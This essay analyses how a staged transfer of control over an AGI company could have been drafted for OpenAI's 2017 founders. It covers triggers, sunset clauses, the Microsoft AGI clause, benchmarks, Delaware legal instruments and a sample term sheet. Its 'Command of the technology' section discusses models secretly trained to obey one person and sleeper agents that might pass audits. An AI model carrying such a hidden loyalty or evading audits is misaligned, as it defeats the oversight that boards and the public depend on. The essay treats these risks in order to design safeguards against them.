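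Altman had proposed a stronger check in October 2015. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he suggested that a Safety Board, starting with himself and Musk and perhaps growing to five, serve as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A second key requires others to agree before a release, whereas an override requires them to find out about the decision, organise and vote, possibly after the model's weights are already public.

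Musk may have been willing to accept an override. In the messages of 4 September about shares and board seats, one writer guessed that Musk intended "your overrule provision" to apply at first, but the terms he wrote down nine days later include no override. The provision was Brockman and Sutskever's idea, so "your" suggests that Zilis was writing to Brockman, which supports OpenAI's attribution of the messages over the one in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

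The memo also tied Musk's control to the hours he worked. This would have given some protection against ill-informed decisions, but it would not have made him give up control. He could have regained any lost power by working more, and he would have had the most reason to do so when AGI was close.

Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI if the company created it. Zilis explained that this meant guaranteeing that power would be distributed after the first two to three years, regardless of what happened to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. The last condition was sensible because any of the three might die, resign or lose his job. Musk's later board plan did not meet the demand because it had no deadline for adding directors.

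The guarantee is also flawed because it ties the transfer of control to a date rather than to AGI. It prevents one person from controlling the first AGI only if AGI takes longer than two or three years to arrive.

Zilis's summary at the end of the memo is harder to interpret. It calls for "an ironclad 2-3yr minority control agreement". She probably meant that Musk's control would shrink to a minority after two or three years, since that matches her fuller explanation. But a lawyer for Musk could have read it as giving him control of the company for two or three years even if he owned a minority of the shares, without settling what came next. A lawyer for the others could have argued that he would have only minority control during those years, although this would contradict the "near full control" that the same summary allows him.

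Even on the most likely reading, "2-3yr" leaves the end date uncertain by a year, and the memo does not specify when the period starts. A drafter can avoid these ambiguities by stating the date on which control ends and listing who can appoint each director the day after.

Musk replied seven minutes later, annoyed, but did not say which term he objected to. Later in August, Birchall told him he had withheld Musk's usual quarterly donation of $5 million to OpenAI, and Musk agreed that Birchall should keep withholding it.

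On 13 September Musk offered his own version of staged control, in which he would lose his majority as the board grew. By then both sides had accepted that his control should end. Brockman and Sutskever wanted it to end after a fixed period, while Musk wanted it to end through the board's growth, which he would be able to prevent.

### Five possible triggers

A drafter can test any trigger by asking who decides that it has occurred, whether the controlling person can delay it, and whether it could come after AGI.

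| Trigger | Who decides that it has occurred | Can the controlling person delay it? | Could it come after AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Nobody needs to, if the contract names the day | Only if others agree to change it | Yes, if AGI comes early |
| Money raised | An accountant | Yes, by refusing investors or paying himself | Yes |
| Board size | Anyone who can count the directors | Yes, if he can block new ones | Yes |
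| A measured AI capability | Whoever runs the test | Yes, by holding back a model or the results | Yes, but less likely if the bar is well below AGI |
| Death, departure or sale | A doctor, court or share register | He cannot delay death, but he can refuse to leave or sell | Yes, quite possibly by decades |

A fixed date is the hardest trigger to manipulate, but it gives the founder a reason to hurry, and he may cut safety tests to reach AGI before he loses control. A trigger based on the system's capability gives him a reason to understate that capability while he continues building.

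One advantage of using money raised as the trigger is that it may track progress toward AGI. In 2017 Sutskever thought computing power was the main obstacle to AGI, so a company that had raised billions would probably be closer to it than one that had raised millions. If the founders had set the trigger at $1 billion of outside investment, OpenAI would have reached it in July 2019, when Microsoft invested that amount. It would probably have reached a $10 billion trigger in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Microsoft's early investment totaled $13 billion, according to Japan Today's *Musk 'wanted 90%' of OpenAI, Altman says in high-stakes trial*.

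Those dates hold only if OpenAI would have raised money in the same way with Musk in charge. He could have kept outside investment below any threshold by lending the company money or having Tesla pay for its computers. A drafter should count all spending on the company's computing, whoever pays. It would be even better to have control pass before the company begins a training run above a stated size, which it has to plan and pay for in advance. That size would need to be lowered regularly because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

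Brockman and Sutskever came close to proposing a money trigger, perhaps without meaning to. A table of shareholdings from September 2017, which Birchall described to Musk as their proposal, gave Musk 51.20% and the other three founders 11.01% each. If the table already included Musk's own investment and he bought no new shares, he would have lost his majority once new investors owned 2.4% of the company. He would still have kept any board seats that the charter reserved for him. Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that month that they were "pushing too hard", in response to a proposed table that may have been the same one.

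Under Musk's plan, his sole control would have ended when the board reached a certain size, but any two of the original seven directors could have stopped it from growing that large. Sutskever had suggested a simpler arrangement in which Musk would have three seats and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman one each. Musk could then have blocked any decision but not forced one through, so he would never have had sole control and no trigger would have been needed to end it. In his reply, Musk asked for a fourth seat.

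Tying the transfer of control to events in the controlling person's life is useful mainly for settling the succession. Musk was 46 in 2017, so a rule that ended his control at death could easily have left him in charge for another 40 years, though it would have settled whether his children would inherit control. The charter should also cover incapacity and name the doctors or court that will decide it, because a founder who is no longer fit to run a company may not realize it.

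### A three-year term, with and without AGI

If Musk had accepted the longest term in the memo, and it had started when the new company was registered on 15 September 2017, it would have ended on 15 September 2020.

The founders had reason to expect that Musk's control would end before AGI arrived. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment would use enough computing power to have a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm. He thought finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments. His forecast put AGI in 2023 at the earliest, about three years after Musk's control would have ended.

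When the term ended, OpenAI's best-known system would have been GPT-3, which could write fluent text but was not AGI under any definition the founders had used. That same month, Microsoft got an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". If control had passed on schedule, a board on which he had perhaps a quarter of the votes would have had to decide whether to grant such a licence. Giving up control would have meant accepting that he might be outvoted on something he cared about a great deal.

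This is the easier case, because nobody would have had an AGI to fight over. But Musk might have put in less time and money during 2019 as the date approached. The term also restrains only Musk, so it would not have stopped another chief executive from gaining the same power in 2023, when the technology was far more valuable. The rule against sole control therefore has to apply permanently and to everyone.

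Now suppose Sutskever had been much too cautious and the company had built AGI in May 2019, 20 months into the term. Musk would have had sole control for 16 months without breaking any promise. He could have used that time to replace employees with AI that obeyed only him. When the term ended, the other founders would have been entitled to a share of control but might have had no way to take it.

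The sooner one expects AGI, the greater the risk that it will arrive before a fixed date for handing over control. If the chance of AGI is 2% each year, the chance that it arrives during a three-year term is only 6%. At 10% a year the chance is 27%, and at 20% it is 49%. Cutting the term to one year lowers that last figure to 20%, which is still a large risk to take by relying on a single date. Brockman and Sutskever could reasonably have accepted three years in 2017, but someone who expects AGI soon should not copy the number. Adding a second trigger tied to the technology would help more than slightly shortening the term.

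### Contingent control in venture contracts

Investors and founders often agree in advance that control will shift after a measurable event. Kaplan and Strömberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, examined 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies. The contracts allocated rights to profits, board seats, votes and liquidation proceeds separately, and often made them depend on performance. The measures could be financial, such as earnings, or practical, such as regulatory approval of a new drug.

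If a company did badly, the investors generally took full control. As it did better, the founder kept or gained more control. If it did very well, the investors kept their claim on the profits but gave up most of their control rights.

This shows that asking for staged control is ordinary. Musk had started several companies with investors' money, so a contractual trigger could not have seemed strange to him. Brockman and Sutskever's request for separate terms on equity and control was also normal.

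Venture contracts usually give founders more power when they succeed, so founders have a reason to reach the milestone and announce it. Under the compromise proposed at OpenAI, Musk would have lost power because the company had succeeded, giving him a reason to argue that it had not succeeded yet or that the test was wrong. The venture evidence therefore supports using triggers that outsiders can verify, but it is little help in predicting whether a founder will cooperate with a trigger that reduces his power.

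A drafter can reduce the conflict by compensating the founder for losing control. He might receive more non-voting shares, a large payment, or a guaranteed term as chief executive under a board that can dismiss him only for stated reasons. This compensation would probably not tempt someone whose main aim was to decide what happens to AGI, but it might persuade someone who mostly wanted credit and a fair return on his money.

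### Sunset clauses

Public companies have more experience with setting dates for founders to give up control. Some charters that give founders extra votes include a sunset clause, which converts the founders' shares into ordinary ones after a fixed period or a specified event.

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) argues for time limits on founders' extra votes. A founder's skills and vision may justify those votes when a company first sells shares to the public, but the justification weakens as the market changes, the founder ages and other people learn to run the business. The founder will often keep control anyway. Suppose he owns 10% of a company worth $10 billion, and giving up control would raise its value by $1 billion. He would gain only $100 million, so he will keep control if it is worth more than that to him, even though the other shareholders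 miss out on $900 million.

A founder facing the same choice over AGI has much more reason to keep control. The power to decide how the first AGI behaves might be worth more to him than any rise in his company's share price, so it would be unwise to rely on him to give it up voluntarily.

Bebchuk and Kastiel suggested that a founder's extra votes should expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unaffiliated with the founder vote to extend them. The vote matters as much as the period, because it lets a company keep an excellent founder in control only if he can persuade shareholders who are free to refuse.

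Later research mostly supports their view that founder control becomes less valuable with time. Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in 2018 that, seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders had permanent extra votes traded at a significant discount to companies with sunset clauses. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that companies with unequal votes were worth more than comparable companies when they first listed, but that this premium later faded. Neither result proves that a sunset clause makes a company better, because founders who agree to one may differ from founders who refuse.

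In *The Problem of Sunsets*, Fisch and Solomon (2019) are more sceptical of fixed dates, because any number of years is somewhat arbitrary and a founder who knows his control is about to expire may act badly in the time he has left. They see more merit in ending control after an event linked to the original reason for trusting the founder, such as his death, departure or sale of most of his shares.

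Their criticism is fair for an ordinary company, but with AGI, the founder may still be alive, at work and holding all his shares when his control becomes dangerous. The periods in this literature are also too long to copy, because researchers chose them by asking when a founder stops being good for shareholders, and AGI might arrive before then. A drafter can still borrow the rule that control ends by default and only people independent of the founder can extend it.

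### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, valuable rights in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether AGI had been achieved. The contract is the closest real test of a trigger based on AGI, although it did not transfer control of OpenAI.

When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI licensed it only pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in its April 2018 charter. That definition matched the draft Altman had sent Musk earlier that month, except that it covered most economically valuable work instead of just "creative work". This changed the test, because much valuable work is not especially creative.

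The party that would benefit from the trigger therefore decided whether it had occurred. OpenAI could have cut off Microsoft's access to its best technology by declaring that it had built AGI. In his first lawsuit, in February 2024, Musk asked a court to find that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. If he had still controlled OpenAI under a term that ended with AGI, he would have had a strong reason to argue that GPT-4 was not AGI.

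In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would have reached AGI once it had systems that could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A similar idea had come up in March 2018, when Zilis told Musk that companies might invest in return for capped profits if OpenAI got to "some semblance of money-making AGI".

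Profit is easier to verify than intelligence, though people could still dispute a forecast of what a system could earn. But profit is a poor measure of danger. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot that was not AGI, or build AGI and keep it in a laboratory where it earned nothing. A founder who would lose control at a profit target could therefore keep it by not releasing the AGI.

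The companies changed the terms again in October 2025. They announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The new terms also made such a declaration less important, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

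The panel was an improvement because neither company could settle the question alone. But its role was to verify a declaration by OpenAI, and the announcement did not provide for it to begin an inquiry itself. OpenAI had a financial reason to make the declaration, whereas a founder who would lose control by making it would have a reason never to do so. A staged arrangement therefore needs to let directors, employees or the panel raise the question.

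In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of the terms in their agreement that still depended on AGI. They announced that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would still last until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The agreement had first depended on a definition of AGI, then on a sum of money, then on a decision by experts, and it now depended mostly on dates.

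They may have preferred dates because both needed to plan and to reassure investors, needs that matter more in a commercial contract than in a limit on a founder's power. Still, the parties rewrote the clause before anyone had to apply it, and nobody else could object because it protected only their own interests. To prevent this, a clause that ends a founder's control at AGI must give the people it protects a veto over changes to it.

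### Benchmarks as triggers

Using a benchmark, a standard set of problems for testing AI systems, might avoid arguments about what AGI means. The contract could require control to pass when the company's best model scores above a stated percentage. Musk had already treated a contest as a milestone when he called the Dota victory in August 2017 the "triggering event" for a new company.

The founders would have struggled to pick a good milestone for ending Musk's control. In his July 2017 message, Sutskever predicted that within three years robotics should be completely solved and AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions. Each might have seemed a reasonable milestone, but none happened on schedule. AI systems matched the best human teams in the main university programming final only in September 2025, and robotics is still far from solved.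 If the contract had tied the transfer of control to solving robotics, Musk would have kept control while AI became extremely capable at research and software.

More recent benchmarks have had the opposite problem. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. By 24 July the best score was 30%. On 3 September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7%, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A board that met every three months could have seen the best score rise from almost nothing to above 60% in two meetings.

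The same model scored 99.9% on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that feeds a model the puzzles and manages its memory. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, and the higher one used features OpenAI had designed. A contract that ended a founder's control at 80% would have led to a lawsuit over which software to use. The foundation also said it was not claiming the model was AGI, so even a perfect score would not have settled whether the danger had arrived.

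A benchmark's questions can change too. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. In June 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the test, issued a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A trigger written in 2025 would have referred to a version of the test that Epoch AI later replaced.

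These results are a reason to set capability triggers low, though they do not make such triggers useless. If a benchmark can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in a little over a year, a threshold close to the top gives very little warning. A drafter could require outside evaluators to test the company's best internal model every month, using several kinds of task and whichever harness gives the highest score. The tests must cover unreleased models, because otherwise a founder could avoid the trigger by keeping his best system private.

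The evaluators should also be able to rule that a model has become dangerous in a way the contract's drafters did not foresee. A founder will object that they could use this discretion to remove him unfairly. He could have some say in choosing the evaluators at the start, but he should not be able to replace them later.

### Combining triggers

No single trigger in the table deals with both AGI arriving early and a founder who stalls. The obvious remedy is to transfer control when the first of several triggers occurs. Anthropic, for instance, combined dates with fundraising milestones in its staged board appointments.

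For OpenAI in 2017, the terms might have ended Musk's control two years after the first investment, or earlier if the company planned a training run above a set size, outside evaluators found that a model had passed a capability threshold, or Musk died, became incapacitated, left or sold most of his shares. Directors he had not appointed could have extended the two-year limit one year at a time, but could not have waived the other conditions in advance.

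More triggers make it more likely that one will end the founder's control too soon. That may slow the company down or drive away his money, as it might well have done with Musk. But the board can still keep him as chief executive with wide authority over research and hiring, and withdraw that authority later. If control passes too late, the board may have no way to correct the mistake. This difference justifies accepting some false alarms, provided that no one person controls the new board.

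The contract also has to cover the period when people disagree about whether a trigger has occurred. The founder gains from every delay if he keeps full control until the evaluators decide, but if he loses it as soon as anyone complains, a hostile director can paralyse the company with a weak accusation. A reasonable compromise is to let him run daily business during the dispute but require the other directors' consent for a new training run, a release, a large sale of shares or any change to who can give the models instructions. The evaluators would have perhaps 30 days to decide, and control would pass if they missed the deadline.

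## Making the transfer of control binding

A founder can refuse to give up control even after evaluators rule that it has ended. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the new company's early days but would not sign a contract to that effect, which frustrated the other founders, Bloomberg reported. They had considered giving him a majority interest and almost unequivocal control of operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

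### The commitment problem

A promise has a commitment problem when nobody believes it because the person making it will have reason to break it when the time comes to keep it. Even a sincere promise can have this problem, and Musk's may have been sincere in September 2017.

Musk saw the need for firm promises when other people were making them, but his own remained in an email. He refused to keep funding OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever made a firm commitment to stay. "Honest Thoughts" also mentions a non-solicit agreement, presumably a promise not to poach staff, that the two men had been considering the day before they wrote.

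A kinder explanation is that Musk disliked contracts. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI cheap computing in return for promoting its products, and Musk told Altman he wanted "No certainty either way. No contract", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Avoiding a contract made sense for a deal that either side could leave without much harm, but it makes much less sense for control of AGI, which the other founders could not have taken back by leaving.

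A small model shows when a founder would break his promise. Let *B* be the value to him of keeping control, *L* the penalty he suffers if others enforce the agreement, and *q* the chance that they succeed. If he hands over on time, he gets neither. If he refuses, he gains *B* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *L* with probability *q*. He therefore keeps control if

(1 − *q*)*B* > *qL*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 0.5 and *L* is 20. If keeping control is worth 10 to the founder, he compares an expected gain of 5 with an expected loss of 10 and hands over control. If it is worth 100, he compares 50 with 10 and keeps control, even though the agreement and the courts are the same. A real founder may also have a conscience, which one could count as part of what he loses by breaking his word.

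A transfer of control due close to AGI is the hardest to enforce. AGI would make control more valuable, and it would probably also weaken enforcement, because a founder with very capable AI depends less on employees who might obey a judge instead of him. If *q* fell to 0.2 as *B* reached 100, he would weigh a gain of 80 against a loss of 4.

The model also suggests that a drafter should focus more on making enforcement likely than on increasing the penalty. The founder hands over control as long as *B* is no more than *L* × *q*/(1 − *q*), which is 20 with the figures above. Doubling the penalty raises that limit to 40, but raising the chance of enforcement from 50% to 90% raises it to 180, and 99% raises it to 1,980. American courts also usually refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above the actual loss.

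The model leaves out bargaining. If control is worth 100 to the founder and six people have the right to enforce the agreement, he could pay each of them 10 to release him and still gain 40. No one would break the agreement, and the public would have no say. At least one of the six should therefore have a duty to outsiders and nothing to gain from the company's shares.

### What a contract cannot foresee

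A longer contract would not solve this, because no contract can specify every investment decision a company will have to make (Yerramilli, 2011), and someone has to decide whatever it leaves open. In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, Aghion and Bolton (1992) analysed a deal between an entrepreneur who has no money and cares about more than profit, and a rich investor who cares only about profit. They asked whether a contract could make the two want the same things and what to do when it could not.

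Economists call that power a residual control right. According to Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, it belongs to whoever owns the asset. If Tesla had bought Cerebras, for example, it would have decided who got the chips in any shortage that its contract with OpenAI did not cover.

Nobody in 2017 could have listed the decisions OpenAI would face, such as those about a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users or an exclusive licence to Microsoft. A staged arrangement should therefore mainly specify who decides, rather than what the company must do. The founder can decide unforeseen questions before the trigger and the board can decide them afterwards, but a few irreversible actions should need the consent of both from the start.

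Aghion and Bolton's best-known result is that it can be optimal for control to depend on circumstances. A later comment, also titled *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that this holds only under an additional condition. The result also fits OpenAI only loosely. Musk resembles the model's rich investor, except that he cared about more than money, and the people whom a badly run AGI might harm were not parties to the deal. A drafter needs only the simpler point that contracts have gaps, and the comment does not affect that point.

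### Five legal instruments

The details below follow Delaware law.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it | Founder dies or loses capacity | Company merges | Founder starts a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes that lapse automatically | Shareholders, by asking a court which votes count | The board and a majority of votes, possibly including the founder's | Votes lapse if the charter lists the event | Lapse rule may disappear | Votes lapse if the charter lists the event |
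| Share with special appointment rights | Its holder | Usually nobody without its holder's consent | No effect if someone else holds it | Merger may cancel the share | No effect |
| Voting agreement | Anyone who signed | The signatories together | Binds heirs only if well drafted | Usually ends when the old shares do | Still binds his shares |
| Shares held by a trustee | The trustee, who simply votes | The parties to the trust agreement | Trustee keeps voting | Trustee votes on the merger | Trustee keeps voting |
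| Outside consent to amend | Whoever holds the consent | Nobody without that consent | No effect | Covered only if the charter says so | No effect |

Votes that lapse automatically are the most useful because the founder does not have to do anything. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* allows a charter to make voting power depend on an outside event, including a decision by "any person or body", if the charter states clearly how the event changes the votes. It also allows a charter to convert one class of shares into another when a specified event happens. A charter could therefore cut a founder's shares from ten votes to one on the day that named evaluators sign a finding. To keep the extra votes, he would have to persuade everyone to ignore the charter, whereas if he had only promised to give them up, others would have to sue him to enforce the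 promise.

A charter can also make voting rights depend on who holds the shares. Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, upheld such a charter, according to *Chancery Court Upholds Identity-Based Voting Within Single Class of Stock* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). That ruling should help a drafter who wants to permanently limit any one person's votes.

A share with special appointment rights can give an outsider seats on the board without giving him any of the profits. The classic example is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966). Two families owned equal voting stakes in Giant Food, a supermarket company, and created a third class of stock to prevent deadlock. It could elect a director but had almost no economic rights. The court upheld this class of stock. The company's lawyer held the tie-breaking share and later became the company's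 president over one family's objections. To prevent this, a drafter should bar the holder of such a share from taking a job at the company.

A voting agreement is a contract in which shareholders promise how they will vote their shares. A casebook from H2O describes it as the easiest method, and says shareholders can strengthen it by granting a trustee an irrevocable proxy, a power to vote on their behalf. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, a proxy expires after three years unless it provides for a longer period, so one that the founders signed in September 2017 could have expired just as a three-year term ended. A voting agreement also covers only how people vote as shareholders, so it can decide who sits on the board but not how those directors vote on releasing a model.

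In a voting trust, the founder transfers his shares to trustees, who vote them for as long as the agreement provides. According to the casebook, people rarely use voting trusts because they are more complicated than voting agreements. The complication may be worth it for a staged transfer. The trustees could follow the founder's instructions until the trigger and use their own judgement afterwards, and he could not refuse to hand over the shares because the trustees would already have them. The weak point is that the parties can amend the trust agreement in writing, so it should require someone else's consent to any amendment.

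The last instrument protects the other four. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, a term that requires an unusually large majority can be changed only by the same majority. The law also gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on amendments that would harm its rights, but this protection is limited. In a 2024 ruling on Fox Corporation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that those rights do not include the ability to sue directors or officers for carelessness. A drafter should therefore write an explicit veto into the certificate instead of relying on the default class vote.

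The veto must also mention mergers. Delaware courts treat a merger and a charter amendment as separate acts, so a founder who cannot amend the charter might instead merge the company into a new one whose charter suits the founder better. Moving the company to another state raises the same danger. The veto holder does not have to be a shareholder, because Delaware lets a charter give votes to the company's lenders. A charity could lend OpenAI a small sum and receive a vote on any change to the staged arrangement, but it would keep that vote only while the loan was outstanding.

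Delaware law also makes simple stalling harder. If a company goes 13 months without electing directors, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to order a meeting. The shares represented there count as a quorum, even if the charter sets a higher one, so a founder can't keep his old board in place by staying away.

None of these instruments stops a founder from leaving to start a rival. California, where OpenAI is based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. The company can end his voting rights and his access to its technology when he leaves, but he will take his knowledge with him.

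### Command of the technology

Suppose the legal transfer works perfectly. The founder's votes lapse, and new directors take their seats and order him to hand over the company's models. If only he has the passwords, he can refuse and keep control of the AGI. The directors would have a strong case against him, and a judge could fine or jail him, but he could copy the weights before the court acted. The new board would also struggle to prove that he had not kept a copy or already trained the models to obey him.

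The directors may not know what to look for. Delaware lets a director examine company records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. But the records a shareholder can normally demand are mostly charters, minutes, board papers and accounts, and do not include logs of who trained a model and how. A drafter should list the technical records that directors can inspect and let the directors bring their own engineer.

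The most direct protection is to require several people to approve access to model weights. The company can encrypt the weights so that nobody can use or copy them unless two authorised people agree. If each had a 10% chance of giving in to an improper request, and they decided independently, both would give in only 1% of the time. If both depended on the founder for their jobs, the figure could be close to 10%, so at least one of them should answer to someone other than the founder.

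The same rule can apply to computing runs above a certain size. A company that rents its computers could instruct the supplier to refuse a large run without both approvals, so that someone outside the company enforces part of the check. This would not have helped much in 2017 if the supplier had been Tesla, because Elon Musk ran it.

Auditors check a model's instructions for signs that the model serves one person. Developers usually give a model standing written instructions, which an auditor can read in an afternoon. A loyalty that comes from training is much harder to find. Auditors would need the training data and a record of each stage of training, and they could test whether the model treats an order differently when it appears to come from the founder. A clean result would be evidence against a hidden loyalty but not proof, because a sleeper agent might pass the same tests.

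Developers can also publish rules that forbid their models to help anyone, including the company's own executives, seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who studied AI-enabled coups, recommend such rules along with audits for secret loyalties. Employees and outsiders can compare published rules with what the models do. But the rules don't bind a chief executive who can rewrite them or train a private model without them. To bind him, they must cover models used only inside the company, and changes to them must require approval from people he can't dismiss.

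Outside auditors could check all of this and report to the whole board. Like the evaluators who decide whether a trigger has been met, they need access to unreleased models and protection from dismissal by the founder. These checks should start while he is still in control, because he will have more reason to resist them once the transfer is close.

### Measures adopted by late 2026

Developers had adopted some of these measures, though mostly for other reasons. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that two people had to authorise access to its model weights, as part of security measures aimed mainly at preventing theft. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 forbids them to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, but Anthropic writes that document itself and can change it.

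On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

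It has four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for hacking that nobody intended. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

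Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this part of the deal a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but her question is fair, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

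By early December the companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed only to "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

The accord might identify a dangerous model, but it does little to stop the person who controls the company from misusing one. Musk has enough votes to choose every director of SpaceX, and Zuckerberg has enough to choose every director of Meta, so each could replace committee members who caused him trouble. One of the accord's tests is whether a model hacks into systems in ways its developer did not intend, so a model that did exactly what the developer's chief executive wanted could pass.

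### A draft for the 2017 founders

The terms below fit on a page and use Musk's numbers where possible, including his four seats on a board of seven and his rough target of 12 directors. A real charter would be much longer and would need a Delaware lawyer.

1. First stage. The board has seven directors. Musk elects four through a founder share, and the other holders of common stock elect three. Musk may be chief executive.

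2. Trigger. The first stage ends on 15 September 2019. It ends earlier if the company is about to start a training run above the size in Schedule A, if the evaluators find that any model, released or not, has passed the tests in Schedule B or is equally dangerous, or if Musk dies, loses capacity, leaves, sells half his shares or controls another company that is trying to build AGI. The three common directors can together postpone the date by a year at a time, but cannot waive the other conditions.

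3. Judge. The founders name three evaluators who own no shares. They rule within 30 days of a request from any director, any evaluator or any ten employees. If they miss the deadline, the first stage ends. When one leaves, the other two choose a replacement. The company deposits their fees three years in advance.

4. Automatic effect. When the first stage ends, the board grows to 12. Musk still elects four directors and the common shareholders three. Three trustees, who hold a share with no right to profits, elect the other five. From then on, nobody can cast more than 25% of shareholders' votes, counting those of relatives and companies he controls. Nobody has to sign or approve anything for this to happen.

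5. Override. During the first stage, two of the three common directors must approve any release of model weights, any large issue of shares and any change to whom the models obey. The three common directors and two trustees can together overrule any other decision within 14 days.

6. Access. Two people must approve every use of the full model weights outside routine work. The common directors appoint one of them, and only they can dismiss that person. Musk's own access ends with the first stage.

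7. Succession. If Musk dies, loses capacity or leaves, his founder share becomes an ordinary share, and all shareholders together elect his four directors. His heirs inherit his money and ordinary votes, subject to the 25% limit.

8. Amendment. Nobody can change or avoid these terms, whether by amendment, merger, sale, licence or a move to another state, without the consent of two trustees and the holders of two-thirds of the common stock that Musk does not own. Any founder, director or trustee can sue to enforce them at the company's expense.

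Musk would have had sole control of most decisions for up to two years and then a third of the board, more than the 25% he called his minimum. Brockman and Sutskever would have had their guarantee that power would be distributed whatever happened to them.

### Trying to break the draft

The easiest way to avoid the transfer of control is to move the work to another company. Musk could have had Tesla train the powerful model and left OpenAI as a small research group that never reached the limit in Schedule A. OpenAI could respond by counting every training run that uses its code or staff, wherever the computers are. It would also need to add up smaller runs over a year so that nobody could stay under the limit by splitting a large run.

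Tesla causes a second problem, because the draft ends Musk's control if he controls a rival. Tesla was already developing AI for self-driving cars in 2017, so someone who wanted Musk out could have invoked the clause on the first day, while Musk could have denied that Tesla was a rival until it had built AGI. The contract would have to name Tesla and specify how much general AI research it could do. Even if the clause then worked as intended, Musk would lose only his control of OpenAI and could still build AGI alone somewhere else.

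Hiding a model would be harder, but it could succeed. The evaluators would know only what the company showed them or what someone reported. The draft lets any ten employees ask for a ruling, but if the company had replaced most of its researchers with AI, there might not be ten willing to ask. One employee should be enough, even though this would produce some foolish complaints. The company's computing suppliers should also send usage records directly to the evaluators.

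Musk could try to avoid the transfer by paying off the people who could hold him to it. Requiring the other common shareholders' consent would have been weak protection, since Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from pressing him about control. The trustees would be harder to buy if they could never own shares or work for the company. But the founders would probably choose people they knew, and trustees who pick their own successors can become a small, closed group that answers to nobody. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation face the same difficulty.

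The override could also have hurt Musk, because two of the three common directors could have blocked every share issue until he gave them more equity, and the division of equity was already in dispute. A better draft would let the trustees lift a veto they judged to be in bad faith. After the transfer, the 12 directors could split six to six. A tie would block a proposal to release a model, but it would also block a proposal to dismiss the chief executive.

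The most serious gap is in term 6, which ends Musk's access to the weights but does not restrict the next chief executive's. The trustees' five directors and any two others would form a majority of the new board. A persuasive chief executive, such as Altman, could win their confidence and gradually gain the control over the technology that the founders had feared Musk would have. The 25% limit would not prevent this because it applies only to votes. The access rules and the requirement for consent before anyone changes whom the models obey should therefore apply to every chief executive and never expire.

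If AGI arrived suddenly during the first stage, the 30 days allowed for a ruling might be too long. The common directors' vetoes and the second approval for access would be the only protection until the evaluators ruled. These would at least already be in force, and Musk could not remove them without others' consent.

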